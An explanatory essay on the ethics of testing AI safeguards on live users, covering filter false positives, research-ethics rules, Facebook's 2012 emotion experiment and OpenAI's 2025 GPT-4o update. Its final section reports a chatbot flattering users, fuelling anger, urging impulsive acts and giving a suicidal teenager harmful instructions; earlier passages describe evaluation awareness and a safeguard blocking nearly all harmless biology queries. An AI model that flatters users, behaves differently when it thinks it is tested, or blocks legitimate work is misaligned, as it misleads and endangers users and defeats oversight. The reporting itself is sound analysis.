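# Who bears the cost when AI safety is tested on live users

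## What a safety test on live users is, and who can pay for it

A live test is done on a service in real use, or on systems and people outside the tester's own environment. Companies and researchers use live tests to answer safety questions about artificial intelligence (AI) that laboratory tests leave open, such as whether a filter stops dangerous requests without stopping harmless ones. The practice is older than AI, and carmakers, employers and emergency planners use their own versions.

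Suppose a chatbot company has written a new safeguard that reads each message and blocks requests for help making weapons. To test it, the company turns it on for 1% of its users and watches what happens. At a small firm, that might be a few hundred people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in 2026 that it had passed 1 billion active users, CTV News reported, so 1% of its users would be at least 10 million people.

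Some of those people will experience a false positive, in which a safeguard wrongly treats a harmless user or request as dangerous. At this scale, even a low error rate produces many false positives. The United Nations University (UNU) describes a recent safeguard with a false positive rate of 0.05% on real traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. If 10 million people each sent one harmless message a day, the newer system would stop about 5,000 messages daily and the older one about 38,000.

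The company could learn part of what it wants to know without interrupting anyone. In a shadow run, a safeguard scores real messages but blocks nothing. Airbnb did this before launching an AI customer-support agent and found that one configuration would have blocked too many legitimate users, according to the programme of QCon San Francisco, a software conference. In a related method called Deployment Simulation, OpenAI studies how models behave by using past conversations from users who allow it to use their data, after software has removed identifying details. Neither method can show what people do once a safeguard has blocked them, such as rephrasing, giving up or moving to a competitor. Laboratory tests have a further weakness because a model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which can change how it behaves. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

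### Five kinds of live test

The most orderly kind of live safety test compares safeguards. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a service and compares the results. It may also keep a holdout group of users who deliberately aren't given a new feature or safeguard, so that it can measure the effect. Either group may end up worse off, the holdout group if the safeguard works or the test group if it misfires. If the company knew in advance which group that would be, it would have little reason to run the test.

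In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of users first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. The purpose is to catch faults early, so there may be no proper comparison. GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide*, an internal manual for introducing new AI models into a programming tool, requires release to the company's own staff first. GitLab then recommends widening the release by percentage of users, and it can exempt selected customers who can't switch in time. The 1% example could be an A/B test or a staged release, depending on what the company does with the other 99%.

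A full release can serve as a test too. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, and it wrote in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that deployment "helps us learn which signals improve accuracy".

In a drill or deliberate failure, an organisation stages an emergency or switches off part of its own system to find out whether people and backups cope. An employer that sends its staff fake phishing emails is running a drill. These tests are usually meant to be a surprise, so it is hard to ask people beforehand to agree to a particular one.

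In a covert probe, outsiders test a service or community without telling the people who run or use it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) re-examines one such experiment, in which researchers put undisclosed AI accounts into live discussions on Reddit. The experiment stopped after moderators, users and Reddit's administrators objected.

Finally, a laboratory test can reach real systems by mistake. For example, a developer might set an AI model to break into a mock company network, but a wrong setting gives the model access to the real internet. The owners of any systems it reaches are bystanders, meaning people or organisations who are affected by a test but don't use the tested service.

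### Who can bear a cost

| Who | How a live test can cost them something |
|---|---|
| Test group | The new safeguard misfires, slows the service or worsens the answers |
| Holdout group | Members go without a safeguard that turns out to work |
| People wrongly flagged | They lose service, or give up time and personal data to prove that they are harmless |
| Bystanders | They suffer injury, intrusion or repair work from a service they never chose |
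| Unpaid moderators and maintainers | Volunteers who run forums or look after free software spend hours finding and undoing the test |
| Staff | Employees handle the complaints, respond to the drill or fall for the fake email |
| The provider | The company pays for the work and can lose customers |

Testing AI safety on live users can cause injury, distress, and loss of service, time, privacy or trust. A test car can injure someone directly. Chatbot tests more often cause distress or lost service, although a failed safeguard against self-harm could also lead to injury.

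Anthropic's release of its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 put several of these burdens on people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic tuned the model's safeguards conservatively, knowing they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and flagged questions went to a less capable model. In biology, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost every query, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Users in other fields therefore got the model sooner, while much of the burden of caution fell on people with harmless biology questions. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) at the launch that it would keep improving the safeguards,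 and in August a retrained filter cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in the company's testing.

Adults can lose some privacy under OpenAI's age-prediction system. When the company is unsure of someone's age, it applies the restrictions meant for teenagers. An adult whom the system misjudges can restore full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service. OpenAI can also move an account from the adult version to the teenage one, in which case it emails the owner and prompts them to verify their age. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes the company conceding that its age checks are "a privacy compromise for adults", though OpenAI called the tradeoff worthwhile.

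Providers can also lose users' trust. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safeguard interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Hiding a safeguard makes the loss of trust worse. One Fable 5 safeguard made the model less useful for work on building advanced language models, and users were not notified. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible after what the software developer Simon Willison described as a huge outcry.

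### What research ethics adds

Most of the useful vocabulary comes from medicine and psychology, which faced the same problem decades earlier. *The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission wrote in 1979 and the Department of Health and Human Services still publishes, sets out the main ideas as three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves what happens to them, and protecting those less able to decide. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens. The commission's example was hospitals in the 19th and early 20th centuries, where poor ward patients served as research subjects while private patients got most of the improved care. A chatbot company would repeat the pattern if it tested rough safeguards on free users and kept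 the finished ones for subscribers.

Respect for persons requires informed consent, which means that people agree voluntarily after being told what a test involves and what its risks are. The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. A long document that nobody can follow fails on comprehension even if it contains all the relevant information.

Full disclosure can spoil a study, because people who know what a researcher is looking for may act differently. The commission allowed researchers to withhold information on three conditions: the study truly needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan, where appropriate, to debrief participants by telling them afterwards what the researchers did and why. Researchers may not withhold information merely because disclosing it would be inconvenient. *Does My Chatbot Have an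 Agenda?* (2026) followed this pattern. Participants agreed to talk with a chatbot that mimics human behaviour, without knowing which conversational strategies it would use. The researchers revealed the strategies in stages during an interview, explained the whole design at the end, and let people withdraw their data or keep a copy.

The United States turned much of this into binding law through the Common Rule, a federal regulation whose text appears in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*. Under the rule, minimal risk is risk no greater than that of daily life or of routine physical or psychological examinations. The term matters because it opens the way to a waiver, which is permission to go ahead without consent. An ethics board may grant a general waiver if:

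- the research carries no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it otherwise;
- any use of identifiable data is a practical necessity;
- the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare;
- the subjects receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The weapons filter might well qualify, since a wrongly blocked chemistry question is usually an ordinary annoyance. Withholding a safeguard for suicidal users from a holdout group would be much harder to describe as minimal risk. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025), on research that deliberately exposes people to social harms, argues that going without consent may be justifiable when the public interest is at stake. Under the Common Rule's general waiver, however, a study that exceeds minimal risk still needs consent, however much it would benefit the public.

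Equipoise is real uncertainty among informed people about which of the compared options is better. In medicine, it explains why a doctor may let chance decide a patient's treatment. Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to company experiments in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*. They argue that requiring strict equipoise would substantially impede A/B testing, so they propose a softer standard, under which a test becomes unfair when clear evidence already favours one version. Even under this standard, a company testing a safety measure can't cite uncertainty to justify keeping a holdout group once there is such evidence. Critics, however, can fall for the A/B illusion, which is judging a comparison to be worse than imposing either version on everyone untested.

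Ethics review requires someone other than the researcher to make these judgements. Under the Common Rule, a review board must have at least five members, including at least one from outside the institution and at least one whose concerns are mainly nonscientific. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in a review. The board checks that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the expected benefits and knowledge justify the remaining risks, and that subjects are chosen fairly.

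### Why most company tests fall outside the Common Rule

The rule covers human-subjects research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates. A company's test of its own chatbot with its own money usually meets none of those conditions, so the rule usually doesn't apply, whatever the test does to users. This is true even though the rule's definition of an intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, which describes an A/B test fairly well.

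The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a company can also argue that its test falls outside the rule because it only wanted to know which filter suits its own product. That argument is weaker if the company designed the test with publication in mind. The Belmont commission also left a gap when it declined, in a footnote, to set policy for social experimentation and deferred the matter to a successor body.

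Polonioli and colleagues note that company experiments sometimes go through internal review but rarely through ethics review. Microsoft and Meta have set up internal boards, though it is unclear how independent these boards can be.

Bystanders would gain little even if the rule did apply. It defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information, which excludes a business whose server is damaged in a test and a pedestrian about whom the tester collects no data. Researchers must report unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others", but the consent requirements protect only subjects.

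Testers can do more than the law requires. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) was conducted without access to an ethics board, but it still obtained informed consent, told participants they could stop by closing the page, and paid them $10 for a task that took about 11 minutes on average. This was easier than it would be for a chatbot company, because the study involved 121 completed submissions from recruits on a simulated task.

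Companies more often rely on their terms of service. Accepting the terms shows that a user entered a contract and perhaps gave general permission for research, but not that the user knew about a particular test, understood its risks or could decline it. Polonioli and colleagues call this a weak form of consent and note that most people never read the terms. Bystanders have not accepted the terms at all. The Common Rule is much stricter. Researchers must tell subjects that refusing carries no penalty, and may not ask them to give up legal rights or excuse negligence. If the risk is more than minimal, researchers must also explain whether compensation is available for injury, although the rule does not require them to provide it. European law has its own requirements for consent.

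### Four questions for every case

We can compare cases as different as a chatbot filter and a driverless car by asking whom each test exposed, who agreed to it, who benefited and who was paid.

For Fable 5's biology filter, the exposed group was anyone with a harmless biology question, including students, patients and clinicians. They had some notice, since Anthropic announced the safeguards and labels answers that come from the weaker model, but that notice did not amount to consent. The benefits went to users in other fields, to Anthropic, and to the public, which has an interest in keeping dangerous biology from people who would misuse it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company bills for biology requests even when the filter stops them before the model produces any output, a policy meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its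 safeguards. A customer whom the filter wrongly flags can therefore pay for the refusal and then pay separately for the weaker model's answer.

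## Facebook's 2012 emotion experiment and the dispute over A/B tests

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some friends' posts from hundreds of thousands of users to find out whether moods spread through a social network. The company did not ask those users beforehand or tell them afterwards. The results appeared in June 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and set off a long argument about when a company may run an A/B test on its users.

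The test addressed a safety question, whether Facebook harmed its users' moods. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer writes in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015) that earlier observational studies had reached opposite conclusions. Some suggested that friends' cheerful posts made users feel worse about their own lives, and others that gloomy posts spread gloom. Other researchers thought the site had no significant effect on mood.

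### A week of filtered feeds

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment's design. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook. Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was his graduate student when the experiment ran. They studied the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that Facebook selects by algorithm because most people's friends write more than anyone could read.

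The experiment covered 689,003 randomly selected people who used Facebook in English. One group saw fewer positive posts from friends and another saw fewer negative ones. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time someone loaded the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of that view, depending on the person's user ID. The posts stayed on the friend's own page, and the experiment did not affect private messages.

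Each experimental group had its own control group, whose feeds omitted a similar share of posts at random. The controls had to differ because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and 22.4% a negative one, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removed about twice as many posts from a feed as hiding a tenth of the negative ones.

The researchers then measured what people wrote themselves. About 155,000 people in each group posted at least once that week, for a total of more than 3 million posts and 122 million words. The table shows how much the shares of positive and negative words differed from the control group's, in percentage points. Cohen's d is that difference as a fraction of the ordinary spread among people.

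| What Facebook hid | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Some positive posts | −0.1 (d = 0.02) | +0.04 (d = 0.001) |
| Some negative posts | +0.06 (d = 0.008) | −0.07 (d = 0.02) |

The largest effect here was a d of 0.02, a tenth of what psychologists usually call small. In a statement that FutureFive Australia reprinted, Kramer later said that people had produced on average one fewer emotional word per thousand. The effect on how much people wrote was larger. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their controls, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer.

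Kramer and his co-authors concluded that emotions are contagious online. The blog post *In defense of Facebook* (2014) objects that people may have changed their wording without feeling any different, since changes to very few posts would be enough to produce such small effects. The software also scored each word separately, so "not happy" counted as both positive and negative.

An average change of one word in a thousand could mean that almost everyone changed slightly, or that a few people, perhaps those already depressed, changed a lot. The researchers didn't measure anyone's health, so the data can't show whether the test harmed anyone. They argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, because even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. If that scale makes the finding important for public health, it also makes the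 possible harm to users harder to dismiss.

### No consent and no full review

Kramer and his co-authors wrote that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts on joining, and that this acceptance was informed consent. The policy in force in January 2012 did not contain the word "research". A later version listed "research" among the internal uses of people's information, but it still did not describe any experiment, explain the risks or give users a way to decline.

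Like the consent, the ethics review was minimal. Law professor James Grimmelmann collected the accounts of it in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), on his blog, The Laboratorium. Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never user data. Its ethics board therefore concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research and that no review was necessary. However, the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, while Cornell's statement mentions only "initial discussions" before the analysis and writing.

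Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, gave reporters a different account. She said the authors had told the journal that their university board had approved the study, on the grounds that Facebook filters feeds all the time. In another email she said Cornell had treated the material as a "pre-existing dataset". The journal's policy required both board approval and informed consent. Fiske had worried about the ethics but decided not to second-guess the board.

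It is also unclear whether Facebook reviewed the study internally. Polonioli and colleagues write that the company's review board approved it, but a former member of Facebook's data science team said that no such board oversaw experiments at the time. Kramer said only that Facebook had improved its review practices since 2012.

In July 2014 PNAS published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, a formal notice that stops short of a retraction. In it the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, defended the decision to publish the study. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule did not stop academics from using the data. But he also called it a matter of concern that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and opting out.

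Kramer also apologised. Time quotes him as "very sorry for the way the paper described the research" and for the anxiety that followed. He added that the paper's benefits might not have justified the anxiety, but he continued to defend the reason for the experiment, which was to investigate the worry that friends' happy posts leave people feeling left out.

### Grimmelmann's objections

Grimmelmann had published his first criticism within days of the story breaking. In *As Flies to Wanton Boys* (The Laboratorium, 2014), he called consent through terms of service a legal fiction that exists to make online dealings easier, and compared it point by point with what research subjects are normally told.

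He also rejected the paper's reassurance that no researcher had read anyone's posts. That would answer a privacy complaint about a study that only observed people, but here the researchers treated people differently. A drug trial can still harm participants even if only a computer knows who received the placebo.

For a week, Facebook gave users a gloomier or sunnier picture of the world, which Grimmelmann considered deceptive because it seemed to come from their friends. Advertising on Facebook manipulates people too, but the company at least has to label it. He conceded that punishing only published research could push such work out of universities and into companies, where oversight is even weaker. His larger complaint was that people expected so little of Facebook in the first place.

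Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, describes "IRB laundering", named after the institutional review boards (IRBs) that approve research at American universities. In this practice, a university that must follow research rules lets an unregulated partner do enough of the work that neither ethics review nor informed consent is required. Cornell's reasoning closely fits this description. If that reasoning is correct, any academic can help design an experiment on people, have a company carry it out, and publish the results without an ethics board weighing the risks.

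AcaWiki's *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, a summary of the same article, adds that Facebook never debriefed its subjects and that it included minors without their parents' agreement. Facebook acknowledged only that the subjects may have included minors. Grimmelmann wanted the Common Rule to cover corporate research on social media users, and thought the Federal Trade Commission could make companies disclose their experiments. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* said his reading of existing law led to nonsensical results.

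He also overstated the evidence in places. A shift of one word in a thousand is too small to support "Facebook made them sad." But the objection about consent doesn't depend on the size of the effect, because nobody knew the size until the week was over.

### Meyer's defence

Meyer led five other ethicists in writing a comment in *Nature* that defended the study, and 28 more people signed it. IU McKinney School of Law quotes the comment's warning that "vitriolic criticism" could have a chilling effect on valuable research. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), Meyer argues more broadly that responsible innovators should test their products continuously, and that the public is wrong to be more suspicious of this than of launching the same products untested. She coined the term "A/B illusion" for this mistake.

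Her main example is a chief executive whose employees aren't saving enough for retirement. The executive suspects that a letter telling them what colleagues their age save would help. Few people would object if she sent everyone this letter, or if she sent everyone the usual one without the comparison. But to learn whether the new letter works, she would have to send each version to half the staff without explaining why, since an explanation would change how people respond. Some managers fear outrage if employees find out, so they follow their instincts and send everyone the same letter.

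Meyer and Christopher Chabris applied the same reasoning to Facebook in an op-ed excerpted in *Please experiment on us* (2015). They argued that when Facebook launched, it created a new way to share emotions, with unknown effects on people's moods, and nobody asked for consent. On this view, the ordinary News Feed is already an experiment, but it has no control group and produces no results.

Meyer's defence is narrower than its critics sometimes assumed. In her reply to them, she limits it to low-risk tests that measure how a practice affects the people who live with it, and that would give useless results if those people knew about the test. She does not accept inconvenience as a reason to skip consent. She also favours independent review beforehand and debriefing, and had said in the *Nature* comment that the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have done both. She and Grimmelmann therefore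 disagree less about this experiment's procedures than about whether experimenting without consent is suspect in itself.

### What people actually object to

The A/B illusion is partly a testable claim about psychology. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, asked people to judge decisions by hospitals, companies and other organisations. Each participant read about only one of three options: everyone gets policy A, everyone gets policy B, or the organisation randomly gives people A or B to see which works better. One scenario concerned a safety checklist to prevent infections in hospital.

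A 2019 MindBlog post, *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections than implementing them*, reproduces the researchers' summary of 16 studies, with 5,873 participants from three populations and scenarios from nine domains. People often approved of implementing either policy for everyone but disapproved of a randomized experiment comparing the two.

The team also tried to find out why people objected to A/B tests. Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) describes a version in which nobody explicitly randomised patients. The effect was smaller but remained. Participants complained about missing consent when they read about the experiment, but hardly ever when they read that everyone would get A or everyone would get B. Some seemed uncomfortable that experts didn't already know the answer. Having a science degree made no difference. Jesse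 Singal, writing for the British Psychological Society, concluded that no single simple factor explains the effect.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, in *Critical Condition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In six studies, participants judged either a corporate policy change or an experiment testing it. The question in one study, according to its 2018 preregistration, was "Is it okay for Amazon to do this?" People's view of an experiment depended on its worst condition. When they found every policy in an experiment acceptable, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself.

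Part of the disagreement is statistical. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) tested seven of the nine scenarios that Meyer's team had used and reported in *Experimentation Aversion* that a corrected analysis removed the effect in all seven. Averages from separate groups can mislead. Suppose half the public rates policy A at 5 out of 5 and policy B at 1, the other half does the reverse, and everyone rates the experiment at 2. Both policies average 3, so the experiment looks less popular than either, even though everyone prefers it to the policy they like less.

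Responses from separate groups can still be informative when large majorities approve of both policies. If 90% of one group accept A and 90% of another accept B, then at most about 20% of people object to either policy. If 40% object to the experiment, at least half of those objectors must accept both policies. The evidence is therefore stronger in scenarios where approval of A and B is closer to unanimous.

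Patrick Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), whose abstract appears in the blog post *Is randomization repugnant?*, addressed this directly by showing the same people all three options in five preregistered studies. They found that people could object to an experiment even while approving of both policies in it. This is better evidence that the inconsistency exists within individuals. But the situation is less natural, because people who hear about a real policy rarely hear about the alternatives. Seeing all three options together may also prompt people to make their answers consistent.

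Aversion to experiments therefore seems real, but limited to some people and settings. Mislavsky and colleagues mostly studied low-stakes changes by companies, whereas Meyer's scenarios included medical care, where people may expect a doctor to choose for them. All the participants were judging stories, so the studies don't show how people feel when they learn that a company has experimented on them. A majority's approval also wouldn't make a harmful test ethical.

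Dislike of the worst condition may explain the anger at Facebook's experiment better than the illusion does. Many people would presumably object if Facebook announced that it would hide up to 90% of friends' cheerful posts from everyone. If so, it is consistent for them to be angry at a test that did this to some users.

### Where the illusion argument holds and where it breaks

Whatever people feel, Meyer's argument might still be right about what they ought to feel. It runs roughly as follows:

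1. The company may give version A to everyone without testing it.
2. It may equally give version B to everyone.
3. In a random test each user gets A or B, so nobody gets anything that the company could not have imposed anyway.
4. The test shows which version is better, and the users gain from that knowledge.
5. The test is therefore at least as acceptable as imposing either version untested.

The retirement letters pass easily because both are harmless, the executive doesn't know which works better, and the employees will themselves benefit from the answer.

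The argument's first two steps require two acceptable options, which companies don't always have. The dating site OkCupid once told some users they were well matched when its algorithm had judged that they weren't. Lying to all of its users about their matches would be wrong, so OkCupid never had the permission that the argument relies on. Meyer makes the same exception. She writes that if Facebook tuned its feed to swing an election, the right response would be to stop it, not to carefully measure how well it worked.

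The argument needs equipoise, or real uncertainty about which version is better, because what a company may impose also depends on what it knows. If a company's researchers suspect that a new feed design worsens eating disorders in teenagers, the company could not defend giving it to every teenager. It therefore can't justify giving it to half of them on the grounds that it could have given it to all. Randomising would halve the number of teenagers at risk, but it would not make exposing them to that risk any more acceptable.

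The argument is much stronger when the version already in use is the one suspected of harm. The test group is then spared that version, and the control group gets only what it would have had anyway. Meyer is describing this situation when she says that a company with serious but inconclusive evidence of harm would exploit its users by refusing to investigate. Even then, as with any holdout group, the test is no longer justified once the evidence becomes clear.

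Facebook's experiment falls between these two cases. People who saw fewer positive posts would feel worse if moods are contagious, and people who saw fewer negative posts might feel worse if cheerful posts make readers envious. Nobody knew which theory was right, so the researchers could reasonably claim equipoise. But they had grounds to expect that one of the two groups would be slightly worse off, which was a reason to watch for distress during the week and to tell participants afterwards.

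Step four depends on an honest motive. The law professor Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to extract more money from their customers, and such tests put the risk on users while the company keeps the benefit. Meyer agrees that her defence doesn't cover them. Facebook's motive is unclear. The 2014 paper describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are "more engaging", whereas Kramer later emphasised the worry about users' feelings. The finding that people write less when their feed contains fewer emotional posts would be useful for either purpose.

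Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that a blind test is better than a blind launch. A test with outside review, an opt-out or a message to participants afterwards could still be better than a blind one, and Facebook could have provided all three. Meyer also accepts that some innovations should go through small trials before general release, as new drugs do, and notes that A/B tests of digital products are usually quick and cheap, which gives their makers less excuse for not testing early.

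The argument also leaves out a difference between giving everyone A and running an A/B test. When a company changes something for everyone, users can compare notes, complain and leave, but the roughly one in 2,500 users whose feeds Facebook changed were unlikely to notice. This objection has limits, since a change to a ranking algorithm can be almost as hard to see when it applies to everyone.

### What Polonioli and colleagues ask of companies

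Polonioli and colleagues accept that companies need A/B tests and try to define what makes one ethical. They start from four principles of medical ethics: respect people's choices, treat them fairly, avoid harming them and benefit them. They ask more of companies when a test is riskier or the change is harder for users to notice. They want informed consent to be a priority for tests like Facebook's, because users can't see a new ranking algorithm the way they can see a new button.

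They prefer explicit consent, perhaps through a prompt like the ones websites use for cookies. If asking isn't feasible and the risk is minimal, a company may rely on its terms of service as long as users can opt out of experiments at any time, or it may inform them afterwards. Facebook neither let users opt out nor told them afterwards.

They would also have companies fill in an "A/B Test Card", a short document answering 15 questions about each experiment. The questions cover, among other things:

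- whether the company could learn the same thing from existing data or another method;
- whether a review board has approved the test;
- how the company will protect vulnerable people;
- what would make it pause or stop the test;
- whether it will publish the results, including disappointing ones.

During a test, the company should track signs of harm to users as well as revenue and clicks. For a new feed, it could monitor whether people's posts are turning too negative. Kramer's team measured something very similar, but as the outcome of the experiment rather than a reason to stop it.

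Screening out vulnerable users, as proposed, would protect them during the test, but the company then launches the winning version to everybody, including the people it never tested it on. If a feed mainly harms users who are already depressed, a test that leaves them out will make the feed look safe. Small, closely monitored trials with vulnerable users who consent would be better, though slower.

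Polonioli and colleagues want riskier tests to go to review boards that mix employees with outsiders and publish their reasoning, at least on request. They worry about delay, so they would let the internal members approve a test alone if they all agree and the outsiders take too long. That concession could undo much of the reform, because a company in a hurry could wait until the outsiders had taken too long and then have its employees approve the test without them.

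They also propose compensating people when a review board finds significant risk, and say the Facebook experiment should have required both compensation and informed consent. The compensation needn't be money, and access to premium features might be enough. A company can't compensate people without telling them they took part, and having to compensate them would give it a reason to drop unnecessary tests.

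## ChatGPT in 2025: the flattering update and the safety router

In April 2025 OpenAI tested a ChatGPT update on a small group of users, who liked it, and then released it to everyone. The company withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had begun flattering people and agreeing with almost anything they wrote, exposing them to a risk that OpenAI's tests had missed. In September it started testing a safeguard that moved emotionally sensitive messages to a different model whether or not the user wanted this, which burdened some users in order to protect others.

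### How the April update passed its tests

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score a model's answers and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April version added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

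Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put pleasing the user ahead of truth or the user's interests. Besides complimenting users, this version validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI checked the new version in four ways before release. Offline evaluations, which use prepared questions and no live users, measured skills such as maths, coding and conversation. Safety evaluations dealt mainly with malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff chatted with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the model to a small number of users and recorded their ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the model.

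*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tested these on users. The best performer was known inside the company as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

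Accounts differ on how clearly staff warned about HH. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some worried about the change in tone and some said the model "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI released HH after its own specialists had identified the problem. Either way, OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval, and it has since called its decision to launch "the wrong call".

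The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Users complained almost immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot answered that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI reduced the flattery by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

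### Why the A/B test pointed the wrong way

OpenAI tested HH rather than launching it blind, as Meyer's argument about the A/B illusion favours, but the results helped persuade it to launch. OpenAI admitted that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch it, and that no test in its release process tracked it specifically. Its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

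The measures OpenAI did use could count a harm as a success, because someone who comes back every day may find the chatbot useful or may be growing dependent on it. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more, but it was a reason not to treat daily use as a clear sign of success. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

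Rare harms are also hard to detect in a small test. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose 100,000 people use the current version of ChatGPT for a week and another 100,000 use a new version. About 70 people in each group would show such signs anyway. If the new version raised the number by a fifth, its group would have 84, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Among 500 million users, the same increase would mean 70,000 more people showing such signs each week. A short test would also miss harms that develop over months. OpenAI said in its first statement on the rollback that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

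The version that OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, as seems likely, it could show which version users preferred but not whether either was safe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. People vulnerable to flattery therefore stayed exposed to some of it so that everyone could keep a more capable model.

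OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to announce even subtle updates, and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which users could choose to try some models before release. These volunteers would at least know they were testing something, although they may not resemble the people most at risk. There was some sign of closer monitoring in June 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated tools had detected an increase in content flags.

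### What is known about the harm

OpenAI has acknowledged that HH was sycophantic and that sycophancy can raise mental health concerns. It is much harder to say whom HH harmed, because it was available to everyone for only a few days, while GG and other versions of GPT-4o remained in use for months.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not attribute these cases to HH in particular, and a collection of cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot. The cases do show that people in serious trouble were relying on ChatGPT when OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material.

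By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in April 2025. He had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the release of HH. The Times reported that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that it gave him practical instructions at the end. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which supports the claim that the product had a dangerous weakness. The courts must decide whether that weakness caused a particular death and whether the company is liable.

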